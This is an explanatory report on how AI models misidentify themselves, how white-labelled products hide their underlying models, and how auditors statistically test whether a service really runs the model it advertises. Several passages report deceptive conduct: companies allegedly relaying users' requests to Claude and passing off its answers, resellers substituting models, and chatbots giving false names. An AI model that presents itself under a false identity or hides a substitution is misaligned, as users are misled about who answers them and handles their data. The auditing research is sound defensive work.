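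In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave new totals of more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July and more than 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, according to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), a short item on a Chinese finance site. Anthropic also alleged that both companies had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, gives the number of requests allegedly passed on by Moonshot as nearly 300,000 in ten days, most of them to Claude Opus.

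Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request made outside office hours. Shortly before the September report, China's commerce ministry had called similar accusations by US security agencies groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry. Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, acknowledged that his company also uses distillation to improve its models, and said it objected to distillation without permission.

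The allegation about customers' requests raises a fifth possibility, that Claude wrote some of the answers in the Kimi app. In those answers, "I am Claude" would be true despite the app's label. This probably does not explain Kimi K3's results in the identity-swap experiment. Kimi used em dashes in 95% of its answers to the deception scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them in none. If Claude had written four in ten of Kimi's answers, and Opus uses no em dashes either, at most about 60% of the answers would have contained them. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can rule this possibility out.

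### What the answer "I am Claude" is worth

A user who hears "I am Claude" may want to know whether Claude is answering. Suppose the only alternative is a rival that says "Claude" 40% of the time unprompted, as Kimi K3 did in the identity-swap experiment. Even if Claude always gives its own name, the likelihood ratio is at most

1 / 0.40 = 2.5

A user who initially thought the two models equally likely should then be about 71% confident that the model is Claude. With Greenblatt's rate of 15%, the ratio would be just under 7 and the probability about 87%.

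These figures assume that no one has instructed the model to give a particular name. For most pairings in the identity-swap experiment, the model adopted the assigned name in 90 to 100% of runs. If an operator may have added such an instruction, the ratio falls to between 1 and about 1.1, and the answer is almost no evidence of which model the user is talking to.

Someone investigating distillation needs to compare how often models trained on Claude's outputs call themselves Claude with how often other models do. Nobody has measured either rate properly. The first depends on how thoroughly a developer teaches a model its own name. Measuring the second would require recent models that had learned nothing from Claude, and these may not exist, because Claude's writing is all over the web.

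A false name is therefore some evidence that a model learned from another model's text, particularly if it gives the same name consistently and control models do not. It cannot show whether the developer collected that text deliberately, got it from a public dataset or picked it up with the rest of the web. It also reveals very little about how much of that text the model learned from. In the fine-tuning experiment, 1,000 answers were enough to change the name most of the time in some models. That is fewer than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, and DeepSeek's total was the smallest of the three.

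Krishna and Jain mention that Lee and colleagues had earlier used prompts designed to expose a hidden identity to measure how heavily developers had distilled a model. Such prompts may find traces that a plain question misses, but a high score could also mean that the developer did little to train the model on its own name. For the same reason, Claude's occasional claims in Chinese to be Qwen or DeepSeek are weak evidence that Anthropic copied either model.

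### How Kimi's false name disappeared

The identity-swap researchers recorded Kimi K3's four claims to be Claude on July 17, 2026. When they repeated the direct question through the same service on July 20, the model answered "Kimi" all ten times. They also reran four of their test conditions, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 answers. If Kimi had still been giving the false name 40% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would have been about 0.6%.

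The researchers inferred that Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers. It could have used a hidden line in the system prompt, a filter on the answers or a short round of extra training. Three days is far too little time to train a new model the size of Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters), so the model almost certainly retained whatever it had learned from Claude, directly or through the web.

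The answer "I am Claude" had become much stronger evidence that a user was talking to Claude rather than Kimi K3. Kimi K3 made no false claims in 40 answers, so its true rate of false claims was probably below 7.5%, which raises the likelihood ratio from 2.5 to above 13. Users could not have learned of the change from the app or the model's name. An investigator could not treat the correct name as evidence that Moonshot had not trained on Claude, because the same model had been calling itself Claude three days earlier.

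## Products whose name does not reveal the model inside

Moonshot sells Kimi under the model's own name, so a user who read "I am Claude" could see that the answer and the label disagreed. Users of many other products can't make that comparison, because an organisation such as a government department, travel company or phone maker has put its own brand on a model that another company trained. This practice is known as white-labelling. Outsiders can learn which model is inside only from a statement by someone who knows, a leaked document or a trace in the software.

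### America.gov and the name "Qwen"

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions using information from about 29,000 government websites. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration runs it. Scribner (2026) noted in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that the site does not prominently identify its AI models.

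One screenshot shows the chatbot answering "I am Qwen". Qwen is the name of Alibaba's models. Earlier that month, the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, told CNBC that America.gov runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026). Google confirmed the use of Gemini on launch day in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026), but the evidence for Grok comes only from Gebbia.

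The screenshot could still be genuine. Gemini or Grok may have given a false name, although recent versions of both rarely did so in tests. A leading question such as "Are you Qwen?" would have made a false answer more likely, since models are especially prone to accepting that name. The chatbot also draws on government web pages, and one that mentioned Qwen could have introduced the name. Or the user may have told it to answer as Qwen in an earlier message outside the screenshot. But the screenshot could also be fake, since it is easy to change the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it.

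It is harder to rule out that the site uses a Qwen model for some minor job Gebbia didn't mention. But his statement and Google's are much better evidence about the main models than a picture of one reply.

Users who knew the models still could not have predicted how the chatbot would behave the next day. At launch, it answered a question about widespread fraud in the 2020 election by citing official findings that fraud had not changed the outcome. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on September 30 the chatbot answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". The Associated Press reported that the first refusals came during the launch event, while President Trump was still speaking.

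The White House did not explain the change, saying only that it would keep updating the site. The chatbot still contradicted Trump about inflation, so the change affected only some political subjects. That looks more like a new instruction or filter than a new model. However, America.gov has two models, and if one is more reluctant to discuss elections, sending it more questions could have a similar effect, and users cannot tell which of these happened.

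### The Federal Register's search tool

Two weeks before the America.gov launch, a different government website did use Qwen. The National Archives runs the website of the Federal Register, which publishes proposed US regulations, and the site offered a Qwen-powered tool for browsing public comments on the proposals. AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the tool was available on September 16 and disappeared the same day, around the time people began posting about it.

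Reuters reviewed screenshots and an archived copy of the site's source code. The code is stronger evidence than a chatbot's reply because it is part of the deployment.

Source code can show which model a page was set up to use, but not necessarily where that model ran. Anyone can download Qwen and run it on their own computers without sending data to Alibaba. The comments were also already public. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the risk depended on whether data had left the government's systems for ones that Alibaba controls. The law professor Anupam Chander saw no immediate cybersecurity risk, though he thought this depended on how the model had been trained.

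Other critics objected to the choice of supplier. Daniel Castro, head of a technology policy institute, said a US agency's choice of a Chinese model during a race with China to build better ones was "one of the most insane things I've ever seen."

The Federal Register story also made the America.gov screenshot easier to believe. Someone who knew that one federal website had used Qwen would reasonably think it more likely that a second one had too, even though different agencies ran the two sites.

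### One name, several models

StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot, kept its name in March 2026 when its model changed from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. President Trump had ordered agencies on February 27 to stop using Anthropic's products. Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026) quotes a memo seen by Reuters: "For now, StateChat will use GPT4.1 from OpenAI". Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) cites a second internal document, and a department spokesperson confirmed that Claude had been removed. This is the best-documented of the government cases, and the evidence does not rely on the chatbot identifying its own model.

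After the switch, StateChat's data ended in May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW, whereas the version running on Claude had data from as late as June 2025. A model whose data ends in May 2024 has no information about who won that year's US presidential election unless someone supplies it. That is a serious gap for diplomats, and they cannot tell from the name StateChat that it exists.

A stable name can also make old evidence look current. In July 2026 the department published a guide for other agencies that used StateChat as its example. Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, reports that StateChat had more than 62,000 users by June, and that 90% of regular users in a survey said it saved them time. But the survey ended on September 26, 2025, three days before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The users must have been rating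 an earlier model, and StateChat had changed models at least twice by the time the guide came out. (The department also warned against drawing statistical conclusions from the survey, because employees chose whether to take part.)

FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal district judge ruled against the government's actions in August, which called the reason for the March switch into question. If the department had then gone back to Claude, StateChat could have looked the same to its users.

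The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, opened with Gemini and later added Grok and ChatGPT under their own names (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Employees can therefore see whose product they are choosing, but they can't assume it will behave like the public version, because the Pentagon uses a special version of Gemini cleared for sensitive information.

In a consumer chatbot, the model can change from one message to the next. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them based on the request. The router failed for part of the first day, sending requests to the wrong model, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

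The next month, OpenAI began testing a router that sent emotionally sensitive messages to a different model, even if the user had picked another. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. That can work only if OpenAI's software gives the model the correct name each time, since the model can't look it up in its own weights. The user also has to think to ask. A label on each answer, like the one Anthropic uses when an Opus model replaces Fable, avoids both problems.

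### Another company's model under a familiar brand

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and presented it as its own. A user soon found an identifier in the software that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 by training Kimi further, and one of its founders said it should have mentioned Kimi in the announcement. Moonshot did not complain, because Cursor had a license through another company.

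Cursor said in its defense that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the original Kimi model. If so, both "Composer 2 is Kimi" and "Cursor built Composer 2" are too simple, because Cursor's training changed Kimi's weights but Composer 2 still inherits whatever that training left alone. The most informative label would have been a single line, something like "Composer 2, trained by Cursor from Kimi K2.5".

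In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Gemini and help power a more personal Siri. They also said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private servers. People who use Siri but don't follow technology news could easily miss the announcement.

Airbnb and Uber use Qwen, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. In April 2026 the House committees on China and homeland security wrote to Airbnb for details, as part of an investigation into the security risks of building Chinese AI into platforms that Americans use.

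On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. The Record covered their findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The models are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairmen gave Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker as examples of companies using them. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American alternatives.

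The chairmen's examples are good evidence that a familiar American brand is little indication of where a product's model comes from. The chairmen are making a political case, though, and a company's use of a Chinese model does not by itself show that any data went to China.

### The case for not naming the supplier

Companies have legitimate reasons for white-labelling. Customers usually want one company to answer for a product, and most don't know or care who supplied its parts. DuPont kept its trademark on Teflon even though few buyers could name DuPont. If a travel company's assistant promises a refund, the customer needs to hold the travel company to that promise, and knowing who developed the model doesn't help.

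Operators may also want a consistent persona, so that customers don't have to get used to a new one each time the company switches suppliers for a better price. When StateChat's model changed in March 2026, its users did not need to learn a new tool. An operator may also reasonably want to keep its choice of supplier from competitors.

Knowing a model's supplier can mislead users, because the operator's instructions can change the model's answers and its contracts can set different privacy terms. Someone who learns that America.gov uses Gemini, for example, might expect the same answers as Google's own app would give, or assume that Google's privacy terms apply.

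These arguments are strongest when the operator controls what the user cares about, but operators often don't control censorship. Research described by CBS News found that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Renaming the model may not change this. In the identity-swap experiment, a Qwen model stayed censored under every name, whereas GLM 5.2 answered far more freely as Claude. An operator that puts its own persona on a Chinese model therefore has to test the finished product rather than rely on tests of the model under its original name.

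How much this matters depends on the product. An assistant that handles refunds may never get a question about Hong Kong's politics, but one that helps students with history will. For the history assistant, "we answer for our product" is an adequate reply only if the company has checked its answers on these subjects and will fix or disclose any problems it finds.

The operator's argument is stronger on privacy. Warner asked where the Federal Register tool's data went, which can't be determined from the name Qwen. A Qwen model on a government server may expose less data than an American model on a poorly run commercial one. Users need to know which company processes and stores their messages, and naming the model without its host could worry or reassure them for no good reason.

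White-labelling is hardest to defend in procurement. A buyer may have to exclude a supplier regardless of its model's quality, as the State Department did with Anthropic. The House chairmen's proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work would require contractors to know which model is inside every tool they use. A contractor whose programmers used Composer 2 on the day it was released would have had no reason to suspect that it was built on Kimi. The government would also have to decide whether a model counts as Chinese when an American company did three-quarters of the training.

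A buyer can get this information through a contract, without the product displaying it to everyone. Keeping quiet about a supplier is also different from denying its involvement. If an assistant that calls itself Alder runs on Qwen, declining to discuss its model leaves users uninformed, but saying that no Chinese company had any part in it misleads them.

### How much case reports can show

Reporters write about a chatbot's identity when it surprises them, not when a bank's assistant correctly names its model, so these cases can't show how common hidden or misnamed models are. They also overrepresent famous products, which thousands of people examine on the first day, and products that leave traces of the underlying model. Cursor's use of Kimi, for example, came out quickly because an identifier was visible. A company that renames its files and tells the model what to call itself may never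 appear among them.

A single screenshot is particularly weak evidence when many people are asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a false name once in 10,000 times and that 50,000 people ask for its name in the first week. The chance of at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Suppose 50,000 people ask a chatbot which model it runs on. Even if it answers correctly 99.99% of the time, someone is almost certain to get a screenshot of it wrongly naming Qwen. If it really ran on Qwen and said so half the time, about 25,000 people would see the name. The number of people who independently get the same answer is therefore much more informative than a single screenshot. A full transcript, the exact time and the wording of the question would also help.

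Several headlines may also come from one source. The Wall Street Journal and CNBC both named Gemini and Grok as America.gov's models, but both relied on Gebbia. Many newspapers carry the same Reuters or AFP story. The cases differ a good deal in their evidence and in the questions they leave unanswered.

| Product | Best evidence of the model | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| America.gov | Gebbia's statement; Google's confirmation for Gemini | Which versions, and which model wrote a given answer |
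| Federal Register search | Archived source code and screenshots | Where Qwen ran, and for how long |
| StateChat | Two internal documents and a spokesperson | Whether the model changed again later |
| Composer 2 | An identifier, then Cursor's confirmation | How much of its behavior comes from Kimi |
| Siri | A joint statement by Apple and Google | How far Apple's changes alter Gemini's behavior |

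None of the evidence in the middle column came from asking the product what it was. To find out how often labels are wrong, researchers have to choose the services first and then test them all in the same way. Some have done this with relays, which resell access to other companies' models.

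## Whether people can recognise a model by its label or manner

Hiding a product's supplier would matter less if users could recognise the model by its brand name or writing style.

### Product names and company names

Americans know the names of AI products much better than the names of the companies behind them. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June and asked which products they had heard of. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March which companies they had heard of.

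| Product | Users who had heard of it | Company | Voters who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | OpenAI | 74% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | Google | 96% |
| Claude | 79.4% | Anthropic | 47% |
| Grok | 68.5% | xAI | 15% |
| DeepSeek | 44.5% | DeepSeek | 42% |

People who use AI probably know more AI companies than voters in general do, so the gaps may be somewhat too large. But DeepSeek, which has the same name as its maker, scored about the same in both surveys, so the difference in samples is unlikely to explain the gaps entirely. Only 1.8% of the voters claimed to have heard of Moros, a company Alvarez and colleagues made up.

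Neither survey tested whether people could match ChatGPT to OpenAI, which is harder than recognizing the two names, or say which model runs inside a product with its own brand. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) also reports use by brand, with 44% of US adults saying they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot.

Some people nevertheless rely on knowing which company made a model. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* quotes a Chinese graduate student who used DeepSeek to keep her information in China. For complaints about her university, she trusted ChatGPT more because she believed the Chinese government would not find out what she said. Her strategy works only if the label correctly identifies the company that receives her messages.

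Users can also misremember whether they saw a label. In an experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of the people who saw an AI label before a chat remembered it afterwards, but 29.5% of a group that saw no label also reported seeing one. The second group may have inferred that there was a label because they knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, which 98% of them correctly reported.

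### How people react to a wrong name

Besides testing 27 models, Li and colleagues asked 208 users whether, for each of seven tasks, they would still use a model that misidentified itself. Counting each person once for every task they would use the model for, the total fell from 591 to 376, or by 36.4%. It fell by only 13.7% when the model claimed that 3.11 is greater than 3.8, and by 28.3% when it answered the same question inconsistently.

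The task made a large difference. After the mismatch, the number of people counted as willing fell from 113 to 43 for education but rose from 65 to 72 for entertainment. Li and colleagues suggest that users might find a wrong name amusing. The rise also means that some people counted as willing after the mismatch had not been counted before it, so the figures do not only reflect one group of users losing trust. The starting numbers are also puzzling, because the comparison begins with 120 people for writing assistance, although the paper elsewhere gives 86 as the number who used models for that purpose.

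The comparison with the arithmetic mistake is weaker than it looks because Li and colleagues asked whether people would still trust the model's other answers after the mistake, but whether they would still use the model for the task after the wrong name. The sample was also young, with 64.4% aged 18 to 30, and age affects which AI companies people know. Among the voters Alvarez and colleagues surveyed, those aged 18 to 30 were 29 percentage points more likely to have heard of DeepSeek than those 65 or older.

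The scenarios were hypothetical, and the participants knew that the name was wrong. Someone who reads "I am Claude" in an unbranded shopping assistant usually would not know if the name were wrong. The survey is therefore evidence that many people would care about a mismatch if they learned of it, but not that they would notice one. 49% said a mismatch would make them disappointed with the developer, and 29.8% thought the likely cause was plagiarism, although a false name alone cannot prove that.

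### What a label does to the same answer

Later experiments have measured reactions to labels on actual answers, though rarely to the names of rival AI models. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to health advice credited to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. According to PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, participants trusted the "AI nurse" no more than ChatGPT. A company may therefore gain less trust than it hopes by giving a general chatbot a professional-sounding name.

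A label can also lower people's opinion of a model. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), Klesel and Messer let 365 people choose between a large model and a smaller, "eco-friendly" one. Those who chose the smaller model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower, which Klesel and Messer call a placebo effect. But people picked their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

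Reputation may have a similar influence outside experiments. Zou found that 60% of people who knew of Gemini but did not use it ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 41% for Claude. Among Claude's users, 76% ranked it in their top three. Good experiences with Claude may have raised that figure, but people who already trusted it may also have been more likely to try it.

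Researchers can separate the effect of a name from the quality of an answer by keeping the answer and changing only the name. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used this method to compare passages by people and by AI, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The labels shifted the choices of both people and AI judges. The AI judges picked the AI-written passage 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when they were swapped.

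*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested how AI brand labels affect judgments of answers, but the judges were ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, not people. Gemini preferred its own answers 45.3% of the time without labels, 11.3% when they carried its own name and 51.4% when they carried Claude's. People might react less strongly or favor different brands. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of 24 engineering students, can't show whether they do, because the students knew which model had written each answer and chose which models to compare.

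### Guessing the model from its writing

Most studies that hide the author's identity have participants judge whether a text came from a person or an AI. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish AI-written news from human-written news. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. But people who can't tell AI writing from human writing might still be able to tell two familiar chatbots apart.

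There is very little evidence on whether people can recognise a model by its manner. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that researchers were right 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell two models apart by reading their output, compared with 50% for guessing. If a reader is right 65% of the time about each model, their judgement has a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or about 1.9. These readers were specialists, and the university does not report how many texts they read, so the result is only a rough indication of what ordinary users could do.

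Software the same researchers trained did much better. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected about 11,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on most of the answers and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On a group of smaller models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when the researchers banned lists, bold text and other formatting. But accuracy was only 59.8% on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. Writing style is therefore weaker evidence for a customer who suspects a company of substituting a smaller version of the same model.

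Regular users sometimes notice a change. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport and private language, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around them. Speed can also be a clue. A Reddit user paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) complained that GPT-5.1 Thinking was returning nonsense in ten seconds on tasks that normally took a minute.

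These accounts are weak evidence of recognition, because OpenAI had announced the new models and users knew to look for differences. They also leave out people who noticed nothing, and no one has counted the people who thought they noticed a change when nothing had changed.

### How similar the answers are

Models can resemble each other in what they write as well as how they write it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and found that different models often produced very similar answers, sometimes sharing long passages. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

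Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenged the description. They repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea followed by many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket.

Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the comparison behind the broader claim. Jiang and colleagues had used software to score how close pairs of answers were in meaning, comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. Two metaphors about time will naturally score higher than a metaphor and a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs still passed the 0.8 threshold for strong similarity. The original same-request pairs passed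 it two to three times as often, so the shared request did not account for all of their similarity. Without people's answers to the same requests, it is unclear whether models are unusually repetitive.

For a user trying to identify a model, the similarity matters even if people are just as repetitive. A river metaphor is poor evidence of which model wrote it if most models usually produce one. The same goes for names that chatbots choose for themselves: a surprising number pick Nova, according to TechRadar's *Why do so many AI chatbots call themselves Nova?*

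### Why software can see what a reader misses

Two models can express the same idea in different words. Sun and colleagues scored the overlap in words between answers to the same prompt, with 1 for a perfect match. Answers from different models averaged about 0.50, and repeated answers from the same model averaged 0.66. An overlap of 0.50 is high enough for two chatbots to seem alike, but a classifier could learn to tell them apart because each model's answers are more similar to one another.

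A classifier can combine many habits that are almost useless separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 independent habits, such as a favorite opening word, and that each appears in 60% of model A's answers and 40% of model B's. Each habit that is present multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, and each one that is absent divides them by 1.5. A typical answer from A contains 30 of the habits and lacks 20, which changes the odds by a factor of

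1.5³⁰⁻²⁰ ≈ 58

A reader who checks only five habits will typically find three present and two absent, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. The reader would need about ten answers to get as much evidence as the software gets from one.

Some AI models can now often tell which company's model wrote a text from that text alone, without special training for the task. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave five models a story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI had written it, without providing a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35.1% of texts from eight other companies. It named the exact model for just one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

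The models in this test also explained their choices. They associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with piled-up adjectives and clichés. A person might learn to look for these traits, but chat answers are often shorter and plainer than stories or opinion pieces. The traits can also mislead. The three most accurate models, including Fable 5.2, attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Even if they recognized Claude's own writing every time, they would be at most 1/0.89, or about 1.1, times as likely to answer "Claude" for a text by Claude as for one by either of those models.

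A product's instructions and the conversation can obscure a model's habits further. In *Forty Questions* (2026), telling models to be "Ava, a friendly assistant" made software 9 to 16 percentage points less accurate at identifying them. A model that takes over mid-conversation may also pick up the previous model's style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a classifier detected Claude Haiku substituted for Claude Sonnet 87% of the time when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but only 54% of the time when it had taken over from Sonnet. Auditors who identify models by these habits face the same problem, but they can choose their questions and collect many answers.

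### The study that is missing

No study of users has established how many people know whose model is inside a product sold under another company's brand. Nor has any measured how often regular users can pick out their own assistant in a blind conversation, or how much swapping the names of AI brands changes people's trust in the same answer. One survey with built-in experiments could address all of this:

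1. Show people products they use and ask who runs each one, who trained its model and how sure they are. Include an invented company to catch guessing, and a Teflon-style question about whether "ChatGPT" is a brand name or a common name.
2. Let regular users of one assistant chat with it and with a rival, without names and under the same neutral system prompt, then ask which was theirs.
3. Switch the model halfway through some other conversations but not the rest, and ask everyone whether it changed.
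4. Show people the same answers with no name, the right name or a wrong one, choosing the label at random. Put mistakes in some of the answers and record who trusts them and who spots the mistakes.

The blind test should include older people and those who rarely use AI. About 200 people making one guess each would be enough to give researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing. They would need more people to compare age groups or particular pairs of models.

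The conversations without a switch are needed to show how often people report a switch that didn't happen. If 40% of users reported a change when the model had changed and 30% when it hadn't, the likelihood ratio of such a report would be only about 1.3.

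## Identifying a model from its outputs

An auditor can test a service's claim about which model it runs without trusting the label or the name the model gives. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, then compares the two sets of answers. If they differ more than chance would explain, the auditor rejects the claim. The auditor can access the trusted copy through the developer's API or, if the weights are public, run it on their own computer.

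### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Li and colleagues measured how differently two models write by comparing their parts of speech. A distance like theirs does not show by itself whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard problem in statistics, which is to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. They used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. When every answer is a choice from a fixed list, its square has a simple form:

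T = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the share of the trusted copy's answers that were option i, and qᵢ is the same share for the service.

As an invented example, an auditor asks each of them 100 times to pick a color. The trusted copy picks blue 70 times, green 20 times and red 10 times. The service picks blue 50 times, green 20 times and red 30 times. Then

T = (0.70 − 0.50)² + (0.20 − 0.20)² + (0.10 − 0.30)² = 0.08

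To find out whether 0.08 is large, the auditor pools all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and recalculates T. Repeating this many times shows how large T tends to be when the groups differ only by chance. In this example, T would exceed about 0.035 in only 5% of random splits, so the auditor rejects the claim. If the auditor had collected only ten answers from each side in the same proportions, T would still be 0.08, but random splits would give about 0.12 on average, so the auditor would have no reason to doubt the claim.

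Questions this simple work because models told to choose at random tend to favor some answers over others. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and used a different statistic to compare the answers. They tested 16 models, pairing each as the advertised model with each of the other 15 as a substitute, for a total of 240 pairs. For the four advertised models they studied in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. Auditing one of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 to collect the trusted copy's answers, which the auditor can reuse.

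Gao and colleagues' test compares longer texts character by character. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. A flag meant that a service's answers differed from the reference, which could happen if the company had compressed the weights to save money or had changed a setting.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer from the service for each prompt. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model and scores every answer, including the service's, by how improbable its words are under the copy. The rank of the service's answer is the share of the copy's answers that scored lower, from 0 to 1. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should spread evenly across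 prompts, with about 10% above 0.9. If 30% are above 0.9, the service is producing too many answers that are improbable under the advertised model. The test works with ordinary prompts, so the service can't easily detect the audit, but the auditor needs the model's weights, which rules out testing Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

### Equality tests and fingerprints

An equality test can show that a service differs from the advertised model, but not which model it is running. To identify that model, an auditor needs to compare the service's outputs with a database of fingerprints, which are patterns in the outputs of many known models, and find the closest match. LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues published in 2025, distinguishes 42 model versions by their answers to eight questions, according to Wang and colleagues. This method cannot correctly identify a model that is missing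 from the database.

A good fingerprint stays the same when a company compresses a model or trains it a little further, so that an auditor can still recognize the model, while an equality test is supposed to detect such changes. Zhu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cai and colleagues, who found that fingerprinting missed compressed versions of a model. Cai and colleagues also showed that audits become harder when a provider substitutes another model for only some of the answers.

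*KBF* (2026) describes a test built from questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it reliably gets some facts right and others wrong. In a comparison of 16 commercial models, the test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider a meaningful amount of money, and it raised no false alarms in the 16 controls where the provider was honest. Such clean results are common in the laboratory, where researchers control how the honest service is set up.

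### What audits of resellers have found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", relays that sell access to well-known models without saying where they get it. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Many of the researchers who used them worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and some other developers do not sell access. If a relay served the wrong model, papers that relied on it may have reported results for a model the researchers never used.

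Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from each of three popular services with LLMmap. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest fingerprint belonged to a model other than the advertised one. In another three, the advertised model was the closest match, but the answers were unusually far from its fingerprint.

Zhang and colleagues measured LLMmap's error rates on three honest services and three dishonest ones that they set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of 24 honest cases would be expected to fail, so chance can't explain 11 failures. However, three honest setups are far too few to represent all the ways a company might legitimately run a model.

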